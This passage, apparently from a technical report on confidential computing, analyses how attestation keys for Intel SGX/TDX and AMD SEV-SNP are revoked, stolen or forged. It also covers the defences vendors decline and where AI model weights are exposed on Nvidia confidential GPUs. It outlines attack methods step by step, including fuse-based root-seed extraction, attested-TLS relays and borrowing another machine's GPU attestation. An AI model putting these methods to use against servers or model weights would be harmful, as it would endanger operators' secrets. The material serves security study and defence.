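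When several blockchains use the same verification code, a forged quote that passes its checks can affect all of them. Automata provides code that checks Intel attestations on blockchains, and the researchers got a forged quote accepted on its test network. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* counts deployments of that code on 11 live blockchains, although several projects that use it add their own checks. Every network that published a response to the two attacks either already restricted who could join or began to do so. Secret, for example, now lets machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud join automatically but requires approval for others.

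### How an update replaces the keys

Vendors respond to a compromised TEE with a process that Intel calls TCB recovery:

1. The vendor fixes the flaw and raises the security version number of the component it changed. Intel explains that a processor compares the number of any new microcode with that of the microcode already loaded, and refuses a lower one.
2. The server's owner installs the update. The chip derives a new key from its built-in secret and the new version numbers, and the owner obtains a certificate for it.
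3. The vendor publishes a signed list of the versions it now considers secure. Intel's list has an entry for each type of processor, with 17 version numbers for each acceptable configuration.
4. Verifiers download the list and stop accepting reports from older versions.

If an attacker stole a key through a flaw like ÆPIC Leak, the last step makes that key useless, because it can sign only for the old version. Until then, the key works even if the owner has patched the machine, since the attacker no longer needs the machine.

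An updated machine does not always get the best status. Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" for some flaws if threads still share cores. Other flaws also require changes to the enclave's software, and a verifier cannot tell from Intel's data whether the developer has made them.

Recovery also invalidates attestations kept as lasting certificates, for instance as proof that a program was built from particular source code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that somebody must then repeat the attested work on an updated machine. If a repeated build does not produce exactly the same program, the operator must also redeploy using the new build.

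### Why vulnerable machines stay trusted

Refusing old versions immediately could cut off many users whose machines do not yet have the update, so Intel describes ways to allow a grace period. In one, a provider downloads the old list the day before the new one appears and uses the old list until the provider has updated its machines or the list expires. During that time, verifiers relying on the provider's copy accept machines that Intel knows to be vulnerable.

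Intel has also postponed enforcement. It had planned to require a set of 2022 updates through attestation from 19 July that year, but delayed this after some products developed problems with the updates. It then aimed to enforce them by 18 April 2023 at the latest.

In *SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied how such delays affected the Secret network and PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect the copyright keys of Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Neither vendor could meet its own security goals, and the researchers blamed SGX's long update timelines and complicated manual update process. After ÆPIC Leak was published, they used it to extract Secret's consensus seed. Anyone with the seed could have decrypted the network's past private transactions, even after the nodes were updated, because the encrypted records were public.

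Intel has since shortened part of the delay. When Downfall became public in August 2023, verifiers could request the new list the same day, though Intel didn't plan to make it the default until later that year. Researchers had reported Downfall almost a year earlier, so even a customer who acted immediately had trusted vulnerable machines for months.

Stricter checks also cause problems. In 2025, Intel's service mistakenly required some machines to install an update through the BIOS when loading it through the operating system would have been enough, according to *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, a notice by an Intel forum moderator. Cloud providers may also supply machines that a strict check would reject. Flashbots' *Engineering Sync Readout* (2025) notes that Azure was supplying about one TDX machine with an outdated component for every five current ones. BuilderNet's engineers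 tested a way to override the version check so they could use the outdated machines.

### Revoking a key from an up-to-date machine

TCB recovery does not help if the attacker takes the key from a fully updated machine, as WireTap and TEE.fail did. The stolen key already belongs to the current version, and there is no repaired version for verifiers to require. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. The vendor can only revoke that machine's certificate, provided it knows which machine the key came from.

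The TEE.fail team built a public bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel added the key to its revocation list and told verifiers to download a version issued after 9 November 2025, twelve days after the attack became public. The bot's sample verification tool still accepted the forgeries because it used a stored copy of the older list.

Some verifiers may not check the revocation list. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* reports that the quote verification library Phala had rewritten for the toolkit lacked revocation checks, without which a revoked key still passes verification.

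To make a compromised Intel server trustworthy again, an honest owner can perform an SGX factory reset, which gives the machine a new platform identity. The thief keeps a copy of the old key, so verifiers must still reject the old identity.

The buyer of a second-hand processor may not know that a reset is needed. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod pointed out that somebody could extract a key months or years before the processor is installed, then use it later. Locking up the server after delivery would not help. Elod asked whether a physical audit and Intel's recovery procedures could rule this out, but the question had no reply when it was archived in November 2025.

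### AMD's root seed

Earlier generations of SEV signed reports with one fixed key per chip. An attacker could install old, vulnerable firmware, copy the key and forge reports for any later version. SEV-SNP's VCEK, which changes with the firmware version, was meant to prevent this attack.

The VCEK comes from a 256-bit root seed in the chip's fuses. When the server starts, permanent code in the PSP, called the boot ROM, puts the seed through a one-way hash function H again and again:

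s₂₅₅ = root seed, s₂₅₄ = H(s₂₅₅), s₂₅₃ = H(s₂₅₄), …

The number of hashes depends on the version of the bootloader, the next program to run. A bootloader with version number 4 receives a secret based on s₄. An attacker who controls this bootloader can calculate s₃ by hashing once more, but would have to reverse the hash to get s₅. Similar chains add the versions of the SEV firmware and the microcode to the key derivation. Anyone who knows the root seed can start at the top of the first chain and calculate the key for every combination of versions.

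Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires only software control of the host and its firmware storage.

Its first part, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the PSP. Milan's signature check covers a firmware file in encrypted form, so an attacker can change the decryption key, and with it the decrypted program, without invalidating the signature. A search of about 2³² possibilities takes a few minutes and finds a key that makes the program's first instruction jump to the attacker's code.

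AMD could not correct the boot ROM in chips it had already sold, so its 2021 fix raised the bootloader's version number. An attacker can still roll back to the old firmware and take over the PSP, but the boot ROM then provides only the secret for the lowest version, so the attacker cannot sign for a current version. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* therefore describes this as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021.

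The second part, BadFuse, gets around that fix. The boot ROM blocks later programs from reading the seed's fuses but does not stop them from writing to the fuses. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this:

- **Replacing AMD's signing authority.** The attacker burns a fingerprint of its own public key into unused fuses, and the chip then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed. The attacker labels this firmware version 255, and the boot ROM hands it the equivalent of the root seed.
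- **Testing each bit.** Burning a fuse can turn a 0 into a 1 but cannot change it back. The attacker burns one bit of the seed, restarts the server and checks whether the derived key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0. Otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the original seed.

With the seed, an attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, even one AMD has not released. Requiring the latest version, the usual advice after an attack on SEV-SNP, therefore does not exclude a machine whose seed was stolen. Cloud companies can instead use a provider-specific signing key from AMD, but this does not help either, because AMD delivers that key through a channel that the VCEK protects.

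MilanLaunchy became public on 12 May 2026. On 29 April, AMD had replied that BadFuse required no action because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reply understates the problem, because the 2021 fix left the old flaw exploitable but limited the attacker to old keys, and BadFuse removes that limit.

Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses and enforcing the seed's existing checksum, which AMD had left switched off. These changes could protect future chips, but they would not make an already copied seed secret again. A customer can refuse all Milan processors, or accept only those whose history it trusts.

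The demonstration covers only Milan, so it doesn't show whether the fuses on Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips can be overwritten. Those chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which stops MilanLaunchy, so an attacker would first need another way to run code on the PSP. Such flaws do occur, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, released from November 2025 onward, for server chips from Milan to Zen 5.

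Researchers have also extracted root keys from Intel chips, though with physical access and on low-end processors. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies extracted SGX's Root Provisioning Key after several years of work. When a researcher from the same company announced extracting another key in March 2026, Intel (2026) responded that the tests used outdated systems and flaws it had already mitigated. These results are weaker evidence against current Intel servers than BadFuse is against Milan.

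### Forged microcode

Updating also depends on the processor recognising a genuine update. In 2025, Google's security researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw that let anyone with operating-system privileges load their own microcode on AMD processors. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability* reports that AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and later added Zen 5. AMD tracks the consequences for SEV-SNP as CVE-2024-56161.

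AMD signs a short fingerprint of each microcode patch. It had calculated this fingerprint with a message authentication code, where a secure hash function was needed. The code's secret key was the same across many chips, and the researchers recovered it. They could then construct a different patch with the same fingerprint, so AMD's signature was valid for that patch too.

A hostile host could use EntrySign to change how the processor executes instructions inside a CVM, but EntrySign does not itself reveal the PSP's root seed. AMD fixed the signature check and raised the version numbers, so customers can use attestation to require the fixed version. The update ends the threat for machines whose root seed is still secret.

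### How a verifier could learn of a theft

A report signed with a stolen key has a perfectly valid signature. To detect the theft, a verifier needs evidence from outside the report.

Processor identifiers may help reveal a stolen key. Intel's quotes and AMD's attestation reports identify the processor that supposedly produced them. A service that kept these records could notice one processor apparently running in two data centres, or producing reports for software its owner never installed. Verifiers would have to pool their records to see such conflicts, and a thief could still escape detection by using the key only once, against one customer.

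The owner might also find an interposer or unexplained changes to the firmware. After using BadFuse to replace AMD's signing authority, an attacker could reinstall the normal firmware, but the burned fuses would remain. A remote customer cannot inspect them, and the chip may by then belong to somebody else.

Anyone who suspects misuse of an Intel key can report it to the company's security team. An organisation that knows which machines it owns can also use Sakurai's TEE Anchor tool to issue its own revocation list without waiting for the vendor. Either way, revocation protects only secrets that customers have not yet sent.

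## What vendors exclude and which defences would work

Intel and AMD have answered most software attacks on their TEEs with new microcode or firmware, but they have declined to fix attacks that use interposers. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), the company's response to Battering RAM, says AMD plans no mitigations because the attack is outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD gave the same answer to TEE.fail four weeks later. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

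### The published limits

Both AMD bulletins cite a table in the 2020 white paper that introduced SEV-SNP. The table has two entries for physical access. SEV-SNP protects against "offline" analysis of memory chips that have been taken out of use, but not against tampering with the memory bus while a virtual machine runs. AMD called attacks on the running bus "very complex" and wrote that they needed considerable local access and resources. TEE.fail copies live traffic without altering it, so neither entry clearly describes the attack. In the same white paper, AMD gives protection from "the cloud administrator" as a reason to want the technology.

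Intel's account is more exact. In a technical paper on memory protection, first issued a few weeks after TEE.fail, Intel (2026) rates both of TDX's integrity modes against a physical attacker:

| Protection against a physical attacker | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | None | Partial |
| Freshness | None | None |

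The partial ratings reflect the deterministic encryption and a MAC that cannot detect replay.

### The dispute over scope

The vendors have a reasonable engineering case for these exclusions. Cloud customers want terabytes of protected memory at close to normal speed, which client SGX could not provide. Data centres already restrict access to servers, traditionally with cages, cameras and locks (Weis, 2014, *Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks*). Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud company that attacked its customers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it gained. A TEE with no defence against interposers still protects customers from hypervisor bugs and from administrators who never touch the hardware. When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack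 (*New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack*, 2025).

Critics reply that customers buy the feature so that they do not have to trust the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". A critic quoted by Goodin says customers struggle to know what they are getting because the exclusion of physical attacks may not be obvious. AMD's description of bus attacks as very complex is also less convincing now that TEE.fail has been carried out with equipment costing less than $1,000.

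Rezabek and colleagues point out that some people who rely on a CVM did not choose its operator. A bank or genomics firm may run its service in CVMs at a reputable cloud company, but its customers cannot verify where the service runs, so they cannot judge whether anyone could have opened the server.

The vendors' position holds for a customer who already trusts the cloud company's buildings and staff and mainly fears its software. It does not support the broader claim that the customer does not need to trust the operator, because the operator decides who can open the servers.

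### What each technical defence stops

| Defence | Stops | Misses | Where the change is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-time code | Key theft through page faults, branch counters and cache timing | CipherLeaks, TEE.fail, StackWarp | Customer's software |
| Ciphertext hiding | CipherLeaks, Heracles, Relocate-Vote | TEE.fail, Mior | AMD's Zen 5 chips |
| Alias checks at start-up | BadRAM | Battering RAM, DDRop | Firmware |
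| Cryptographic integrity | DDRop's attack on a victim's debug setting | TEE.fail, DDRop's forged measurement | Some Intel chips |
| Randomised encryption | CipherLeaks, WireTap, TEE.fail | DDRop, spying on addresses | New silicon, or partly in software |
| Counters with a hash tree | BadRAM, Battering RAM, DDRop | Foreshadow, Plundervolt, spying on addresses | New silicon |

Constant-time code is the only one of these defences that developers can fully provide themselves. They may need it more on TDX, where Intel changed the handling of cached data to stop untrusted software from using the cache to attack protected memory. Intel acknowledges that this change also lets an attacker see which 64-byte line a guest has used, and refers developers to its coding guidance.

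Intel's firmware checks for aliases at start-up by comparing the memory layout with known-good configurations, then locks the settings so the hypervisor cannot change them. Neither step stops an interposer that starts altering signals later.

In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor computes a MAC for each 64-byte line from the ciphertext, the encrypted address, the ownership bit and a secret key. Including the address lets the processor detect a line that an attacker has moved, but not one replayed in its original place. The mode also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits by rapidly accessing neighbouring memory cells. Intel stores the MAC in space that server memory reserves for error correction. This uses no extra bandwidth, but turning the mode on reduces reliability because it leaves less space for correcting ordinary faults.

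Randomised encryption would make every write produce a new ciphertext. Software can imitate this by adding changing data to each 16-byte block. Suppose a program repeatedly stores a yes-or-no answer in one block and fills the rest of the block with zeros. An interposer captures only two different ciphertexts, one for each answer. If the filler is a fixed random number instead, a dictionary made elsewhere no longer matches the ciphertexts, but there are still only two. Only a filler that changes on every write removes the pattern. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes one such scheme from the researchers, which pairs every 8 bytes of data with an 8-byte counter and so doubles the memory the data needs.

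Like the masking tools for SEV-SNP, this method protects only code rewritten to use it. Customers cannot rewrite the Intel enclave from which TEE.fail extracted a certification key, so Intel would have to. Changing the ciphertext also does not prevent replay attacks.

### The cost of a hash tree

Client SGX detected replay using a tree of counters and checksums with its root on the chip, but the tree covered at most 256 megabytes of memory. A server might need one that covers a terabyte.

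Divided into 64-byte blocks, a terabyte contains 2⁴⁰ ÷ 2⁶ = 2³⁴ blocks. If each node of the tree covers eight children, every level has one-eighth as many nodes as the level below. After eleven levels, 2³⁴ ÷ 8¹¹ = 2 nodes remain, and the chip can easily hold both. With 64 bytes per node, the levels have these sizes:

| Level | Nodes | Size of the level | Data covered by one node |
|---|---|---|---|
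| 1 | 2³¹ | 128 GB | 512 bytes |
| 2 | 2²⁸ | 16 GB | 4 KB |
| 3 | 2²⁵ | 2 GB | 32 KB |
| 4 | 2²² | 256 MB | 256 KB |
| 5 | 2¹⁹ | 32 MB | 2 MB |
| 6 | 2¹⁶ | 4 MB | 16 MB |
| 7 to 11 | 2¹³ down to 2 | About 0.6 MB in total | 128 MB or more |

The whole tree takes about 146 gigabytes. An 8-byte MAC for every data block adds 128 gigabytes, for a total of 274 gigabytes, or 27% of the protected memory. This is close to Wilke's estimate of a quarter for client SGX.

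Memory traffic is the larger problem. If the chip holds only the top level of the tree, reading one block means fetching the block, its MAC and ten nodes, which takes twelve memory accesses instead of one. The processor can calculate all the addresses in advance and fetch the nodes in parallel, so the delay need not grow twelvefold, but the memory bus still has to carry all the extra data.

Caching reduces the number of memory accesses. An attacker outside the chip cannot alter a node that the processor has already checked and kept in its cache, so the next check can stop when it reaches that node. Levels 6 to 11 together need less than 5 megabytes. With those levels in the cache, the worst case falls from twelve accesses to seven: the block, its MAC and five nodes.

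A program that reads memory in order has much less overhead than the worst case, because each level-1 node serves eight consecutive blocks and each level-2 node serves 64. The tree adds 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7 of an access per block and the MACs add another 1/8, so traffic rises by about 27%. A database that reads scattered addresses across a large memory comes closer to the worst case. Writes also change the nodes above each block, although a cache can combine several changes before sending them to memory.

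These figures count memory accesses, so the effect on running time depends on how often a program needs data not in the cache. Johnson and colleagues cite many studies in which programs that used a lot of SGX memory ran slower, and they attribute this to the bandwidth needed to fetch the tree. Without the tree, encryption adds only a small delay to each access.

Using 4-kilobyte blocks would shrink the tree and MACs from 274 gigabytes to about 4, but the processor would have to fetch a whole block to check a single byte. Larger blocks therefore suit chips that process data in long runs. *SeDA* (2025) proposes them for neural-network accelerators, with separate MACs for blocks, for whole layers and for the whole model. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) also identifies the extra memory accesses as the main source of overhead in a conventional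 tree. General-purpose servers run too many kinds of program to rely on such regular access.

Even a full tree would leave other attacks open, since Foreshadow, Plundervolt and spying on addresses all worked against client SGX.

### Which flaws need new silicon

Updates cannot fix deterministic encryption or the lack of freshness on machines already in use, because microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine. WireTap, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop will therefore keep working on existing servers, except where cryptographic integrity blocks part of an attack.

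Replacement chips do not appear close. Intel's paper covers its server processors from the third Xeon generation onward and lists no mode that protects against physical replay. It says future chips may support more encryption modes but describes none that would add freshness. In September 2026, Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

Some research on new TEEs also excludes physical attacks from its threat model, as Intel and AMD do. *KingsGuard* (Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a processor that tracks sensitive data inside an enclave and blocks unauthorised copies from leaving. The design addresses bugs in enclave code and leaks through shared registers, and it slowed programs by 5.69% on average.

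### Proving who holds a machine

Until the hardware changes, a customer can try to use only machines that attackers cannot physically reach. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that developers can handle most side channels in their applications, but physical attacks force users to trust the machine's location. Ordinary attestation does not identify that location, so several groups have proposed extending it.

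Rezabek and colleagues use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software started a machine and signs the record. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its data centres. A customer then obtains signed statements from the TEE and the TPM and compares their measurements of how the CVM started. If the measurements match, both statements come from the same machine, so an attacker cannot combine a statement from a TEE on a workbench with one from a TPM in a real data centre. The team built the system for TDX on Google Cloud. SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements that the comparison needs.

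Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own weaknesses and adds roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to each check. TEE Anchor uses a simpler method, a list of approved processors. The organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for its processor's identifier, and the customer checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation report or the vendor's certificates. This check takes about 5 milliseconds. An attestation key stolen from a machine outside the list does not help an attacker, because the vendor's certificates tie the key to that machine's identifier.

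Intel has proposed a similar scheme for SGX and TDX, called Platform Ownership Endorsements. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe a statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, signed by the owner or cloud company rather than Intel. Intel has released a first version of a tool that extracts the machine identifiers for the scheme. By default an endorsement lasts five years, and the format has no built-in way to revoke it. A server sold after one year could pass as the old owner's for another four, unless customers learn of the sale another way. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods.

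In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, several organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations, and add a machine by majority vote. Evidence can include a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag. Sakurai considers this process expensive, but it does not require trusting a single company.

All of these schemes work against an outsider who owns a genuine processor and wants to pass it off as a cloud company's. They protect much less against an attacker who had the processor before the cloud company did. If someone used BadFuse to copy a Milan chip's root seed before the company received the chip, it would still appear on the approved list under its correct identifier. The schemes also do not protect a customer from the listed organisation, its technicians, or a government that can compel it to cooperate. Sakurai's threat model expressly assumes that attackers cannot reach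 the organisation's machines.

### Guarding the hardware

The owner of a data centre can open its servers and look for interposers, but would have to repeat the inspection after every maintenance visit because an attacker could install one after delivery. To find a memory module altered for BadRAM, the inspector has to read its SPD chip and compare the size recorded there with the size the manufacturer sold it as.

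Hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks keep signing keys, go further by erasing their keys when sensors detect an attempt to open the case. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that protecting an entire computer against physical threats would require such mechanisms. Such an enclosure could stop someone from adding an interposer later, but it would leave in place one that was already inside when the owner sealed it. It would also complicate repairs, because a technician could not replace a faulty memory module without triggering the erasure.

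A remote customer would also need proof that the enclosure exists and is intact, which current attestation reports do not contain. Soldering memory onto the board would make an interposer harder to fit, but another commenter objects that a remote customer would need proof of this too.

### Relaying an attested connection

Even a well-guarded machine with a genuine report may not be the machine that receives a customer's data. Many services use attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A common version relies on the hash of the server's public key in the attestation report. Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshakefail CVE-2026-33697*, describes how this fails if an attacker obtains the matching private key:

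1. The client connects to the attacker's machine and sends a random number.
2. The attacker passes the number to the genuine CVM, which returns a genuine report.
3. The attacker forwards the report to the client and uses the stolen private key to complete the connection.
4. The client sends its data to the attacker, who can read them and pass the requests on to the genuine service. The client gets correct answers and notices nothing.

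According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), Sardar's team tested seven ways of binding a report to a connection, and none prevented relays. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp among the affected products. CVE-2026-33697, however, covers only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a system for running AI in CVMs, on both TDX and SEV-SNP, according to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*. No patch existed when the entry appeared in March 2026. In July, Sardar announced five more vulnerabilities still in confidential disclosure, three of them rated 9.1 out of 10.

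The attacker must first steal a private key that may exist only briefly. This is difficult, but the earlier attacks on CVMs show that a hostile host can sometimes do it. The database entry lists physical access, speculative execution and side channels as possible methods.

A list of approved processors does not detect this relay, because the report comes from an approved machine. Sakurai argues that the list still helps because nobody can physically extract the key from a guarded machine, but assumes that the key does not leak through software. The list works better against diversion, a related attack that steers a client to another machine running the same software, as long as that machine is not on the list.

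A fuller fix would tie the attestation report to each connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TLSLatch, which attests that the temporary key material for each connection originated inside the CVM. It holds back outgoing traffic until that check succeeds and requires no changes to the application or its certificates.

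## Where model weights are exposed on confidential GPUs

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Large models run on GPUs, which have their own memory, so a CVM that protected only the CPU could not protect the weights once it sent them to the GPU. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs in 2023 with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. The feature extends a CVM's protection to the GPU, and most GPU programs run under it unchanged.

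### The path of the weights

A server typically loads an encrypted model in six steps:

1. The host starts a CVM under TDX or SEV-SNP and assigns it a whole GPU. The weights are still encrypted on disk, and a key service under the model owner's control holds the key.
2. Nvidia's driver, running in the CVM, and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive session keys from it, 44 of them on an H100, for different parts of the GPU and directions of travel.
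3. The CVM presents attestation reports from the CPU and the GPU. If the key service accepts both, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection.
4. The CVM decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.
5. The GPU cannot read that memory. The CVM therefore encrypts the weights again, with a session key, and copies them to a bounce buffer, a staging area in memory that the host can read.
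6. The GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its devices. It checks and decrypts the data, stores the weights in a protected region of its own memory and computes on them there.

| Stage | What is in plaintext | What protects it | Attacks that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Nothing | Encryption | None without the key |
| Key release | The key, at the receiving end | Attestation | Forged reports (TEE.fail, BadFuse, Fabricked, DDRop) |
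| CVM | Key and weights inside the processor; both encrypted in memory | The CPU's TEE | Skyfall and Heracles for keys; Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus, Mior and DDRop for memory contents |
| CPU–GPU link | Some control data, but not the weights | Session keys | Theft of those keys from the CVM |
| GPU memory | The weights | Access checks and the chip's packaging | Commands from a compromised CVM; probing inside the package |
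| Links between GPUs | Everything on Hopper | Encryption from Blackwell onward | Tapping the links on Hopper |

Firmware updates stop the listed attacks on AMD's start-up and Skyfall, but TEE.fail and DDRop still work on existing servers, within the limits of their memory settings.

The link to the GPU has better cryptography than the server's main memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a scheme that combines a key with a counter and adds an authentication tag to each message. Sending the same weights twice therefore produces two different ciphertexts. If the host records message 5 and replays it when the GPU expects message 6, the GPU uses its own counter, so the tag does not match and decryption fails. This gives the link freshness, which TDX and SEV-SNP memory lacks.

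### Why the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) points out that the CVM holds all sensitive code and data before the GPU receives them, and has full privileges to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into the CVM during loading can read the weights. Even if the CPU's copy is erased after loading, an attacker who breaks in later can take the session keys and decrypt a recording of the CPU-GPU link, or instruct the GPU to copy the weights back.

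Loading also takes time. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured at most 15 gigabytes per second from CPU to GPU in confidential mode on Nvidia's B300. At that speed, a terabyte of weights takes more than a minute to cross one link. A hostile hypervisor can extend that time by pausing the CVM partway through.

The attacks on the CPU's TEE give different amounts of access. Switching on a CVM's debug mode exposes all its memory, including any weights. Skyfall recovers little data, but a single disk key is enough to decrypt the weights if the host also stores them in encrypted form. A passive interposer is poorly suited to reading data as varied as weights, but on Intel servers it can extract the key that attestation relies on, which the attacker can then use to request the model key from the key service.

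Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against interposers on both PCIe and the server's DDR memory as one of Nvidia's goals, which is hard to reconcile with this dependence. Nvidia controls the encryption on PCIe, but it leaves protection of the CVM's memory to Intel and AMD, and both companies exclude interposer attacks from what they promise to prevent. TEE.fail broke the memory protection on DDR5 about two months after Nvidia's August 2025 white paper.

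Nvidia and the CPU makers plan to replace the bounce buffer with trusted I/O, in which the GPU reads the CVM's private memory directly and hardware encrypts the link. Linux received its first support for trusted I/O in February 2026, according to Gu and colleagues, but that June Verma and Drean described it as still awaiting wider software support. Trusted I/O would remove a copying step and the risk of leaving data unencrypted in the bounce buffer, but protecting the weights would still depend on the CPU because they would pass through the CVM's memory.

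### What the GPU itself protects

When an H100 starts in confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and from most of the GPU's control registers. The GPU's compute engines can use only the protected region. Its copy engines can move data out of that region, but they encrypt it first. The GPU also turns off its performance counters and hardware debugging port.

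Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16-megabyte register range, four bytes at a time. In confidential mode, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads returned zero, and another 1,042 returned other values. Nvidia does not document what most of the registers do, so the researchers could not establish whether the visible ones are harmless. They asked Nvidia why each needs to remain readable.

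The weights remain unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The H100 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted in the same package as the processor. An attacker can insert an interposer into a server's memory socket, but would have to open the package to reach the wires to HBM. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Nvidia's threat model covers "basic" physical attacks but excludes "sophisticated" ones such as these.

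### What Blackwell and Rubin encrypt

A model too large for one GPU is split across several, which exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connections. One CVM can use up to eight Hopper GPUs, but Hopper doesn't encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. When a model is answering requests, this traffic is mostly partial results rather than weights, but some training methods also send weights over NVLink.

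Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink in hardware, but the software came later than the chips. In August 2025, it still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per CVM, according to Nvidia's release notes (Nvidia, 2025). A user later confirmed in the Nvidia forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* that eight B200 GPUs were working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590.

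Sources disagree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their on-package memory (HBM). Chrapek, Copik and colleagues write in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) that the B100 introduced HBM encryption, but they tested only the H100 and noted that no cloud provider yet offered the B100 in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, who ran Blackwell GPUs in that mode, say that HBM stays unencrypted.

Nvidia's documents support Verma and Drean's account. The August 2025 white paper presents NVLink encryption as Blackwell's addition and does not mention encrypted HBM. In release notes from the same month, Nvidia says that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts its traffic to them, but the entry for the B200, which uses HBM, does not mention such encryption. Nvidia would have good reason to advertise HBM encryption if the B200 had it, so the B200 and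 B300 almost certainly keep weights in plaintext in HBM, though Nvidia does not state this outright in either document.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU link | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| On-package memory | Unencrypted | Almost certainly unencrypted | Not specified |
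| Most GPUs in one protected group | 8 | 8 | 72 |

In Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, one security domain covers a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that every bus is "encrypted in transit". Nvidia also promises to protect the GPUs' memory, but that could mean access checks alone, as on Hopper, so these statements do not establish that Rubin encrypts HBM.

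Because the rack uses Nvidia's Vera CPUs, attacks on AMD's PSP or Intel's signing enclaves would not apply directly. The weights would still depend on the CPU's protections, and Vera's have had much less public testing than Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Borrowing another machine's GPU report

A GPU proves its identity with a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip. It uses this key to sign a report containing up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings, which a verifier compares with values that Nvidia publishes. The report shows that a genuine GPU is in the expected state, but not which CVM is using it.

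Normally, the CVM's software supplies the missing connection. It obtains the report from the GPU attached to it and sends work only to that GPU. The CPU's attestation assures the customer that this software is running unaltered. Once an attacker can forge the CPU's attestation, that assurance disappears:

1. The attacker runs the customer's software on an unprotected computer and forges a TDX report for it.
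2. The customer's verifier asks for evidence of a confidential GPU and sends a fresh random number.
3. The attacker passes the number to a different computer that has a genuine GPU in confidential mode. That GPU signs a valid report.
4. The attacker presents the forged CPU report and the genuine GPU report together. Both signatures are valid, and the customer releases the secret to the unprotected computer.

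In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own. They needed an Intel key taken from the memory bus to forge the TDX attestation, but did not have to break the GPU or extract its signing key.

Nvidia could bind the two reports by having the GPU sign a value that identifies the CVM, such as a hash of its public key. This would stop an attacker from using a report from an unrelated GPU, but it would not protect the weights if the attacker also owned a confidential GPU. In the start-up process Nvidia describes, the CVM checks the GPU, but the GPU does not check the CVM, so the attacker could attach their GPU to an unprotected virtual machine, produce correctly bound reports and still receive the model key.

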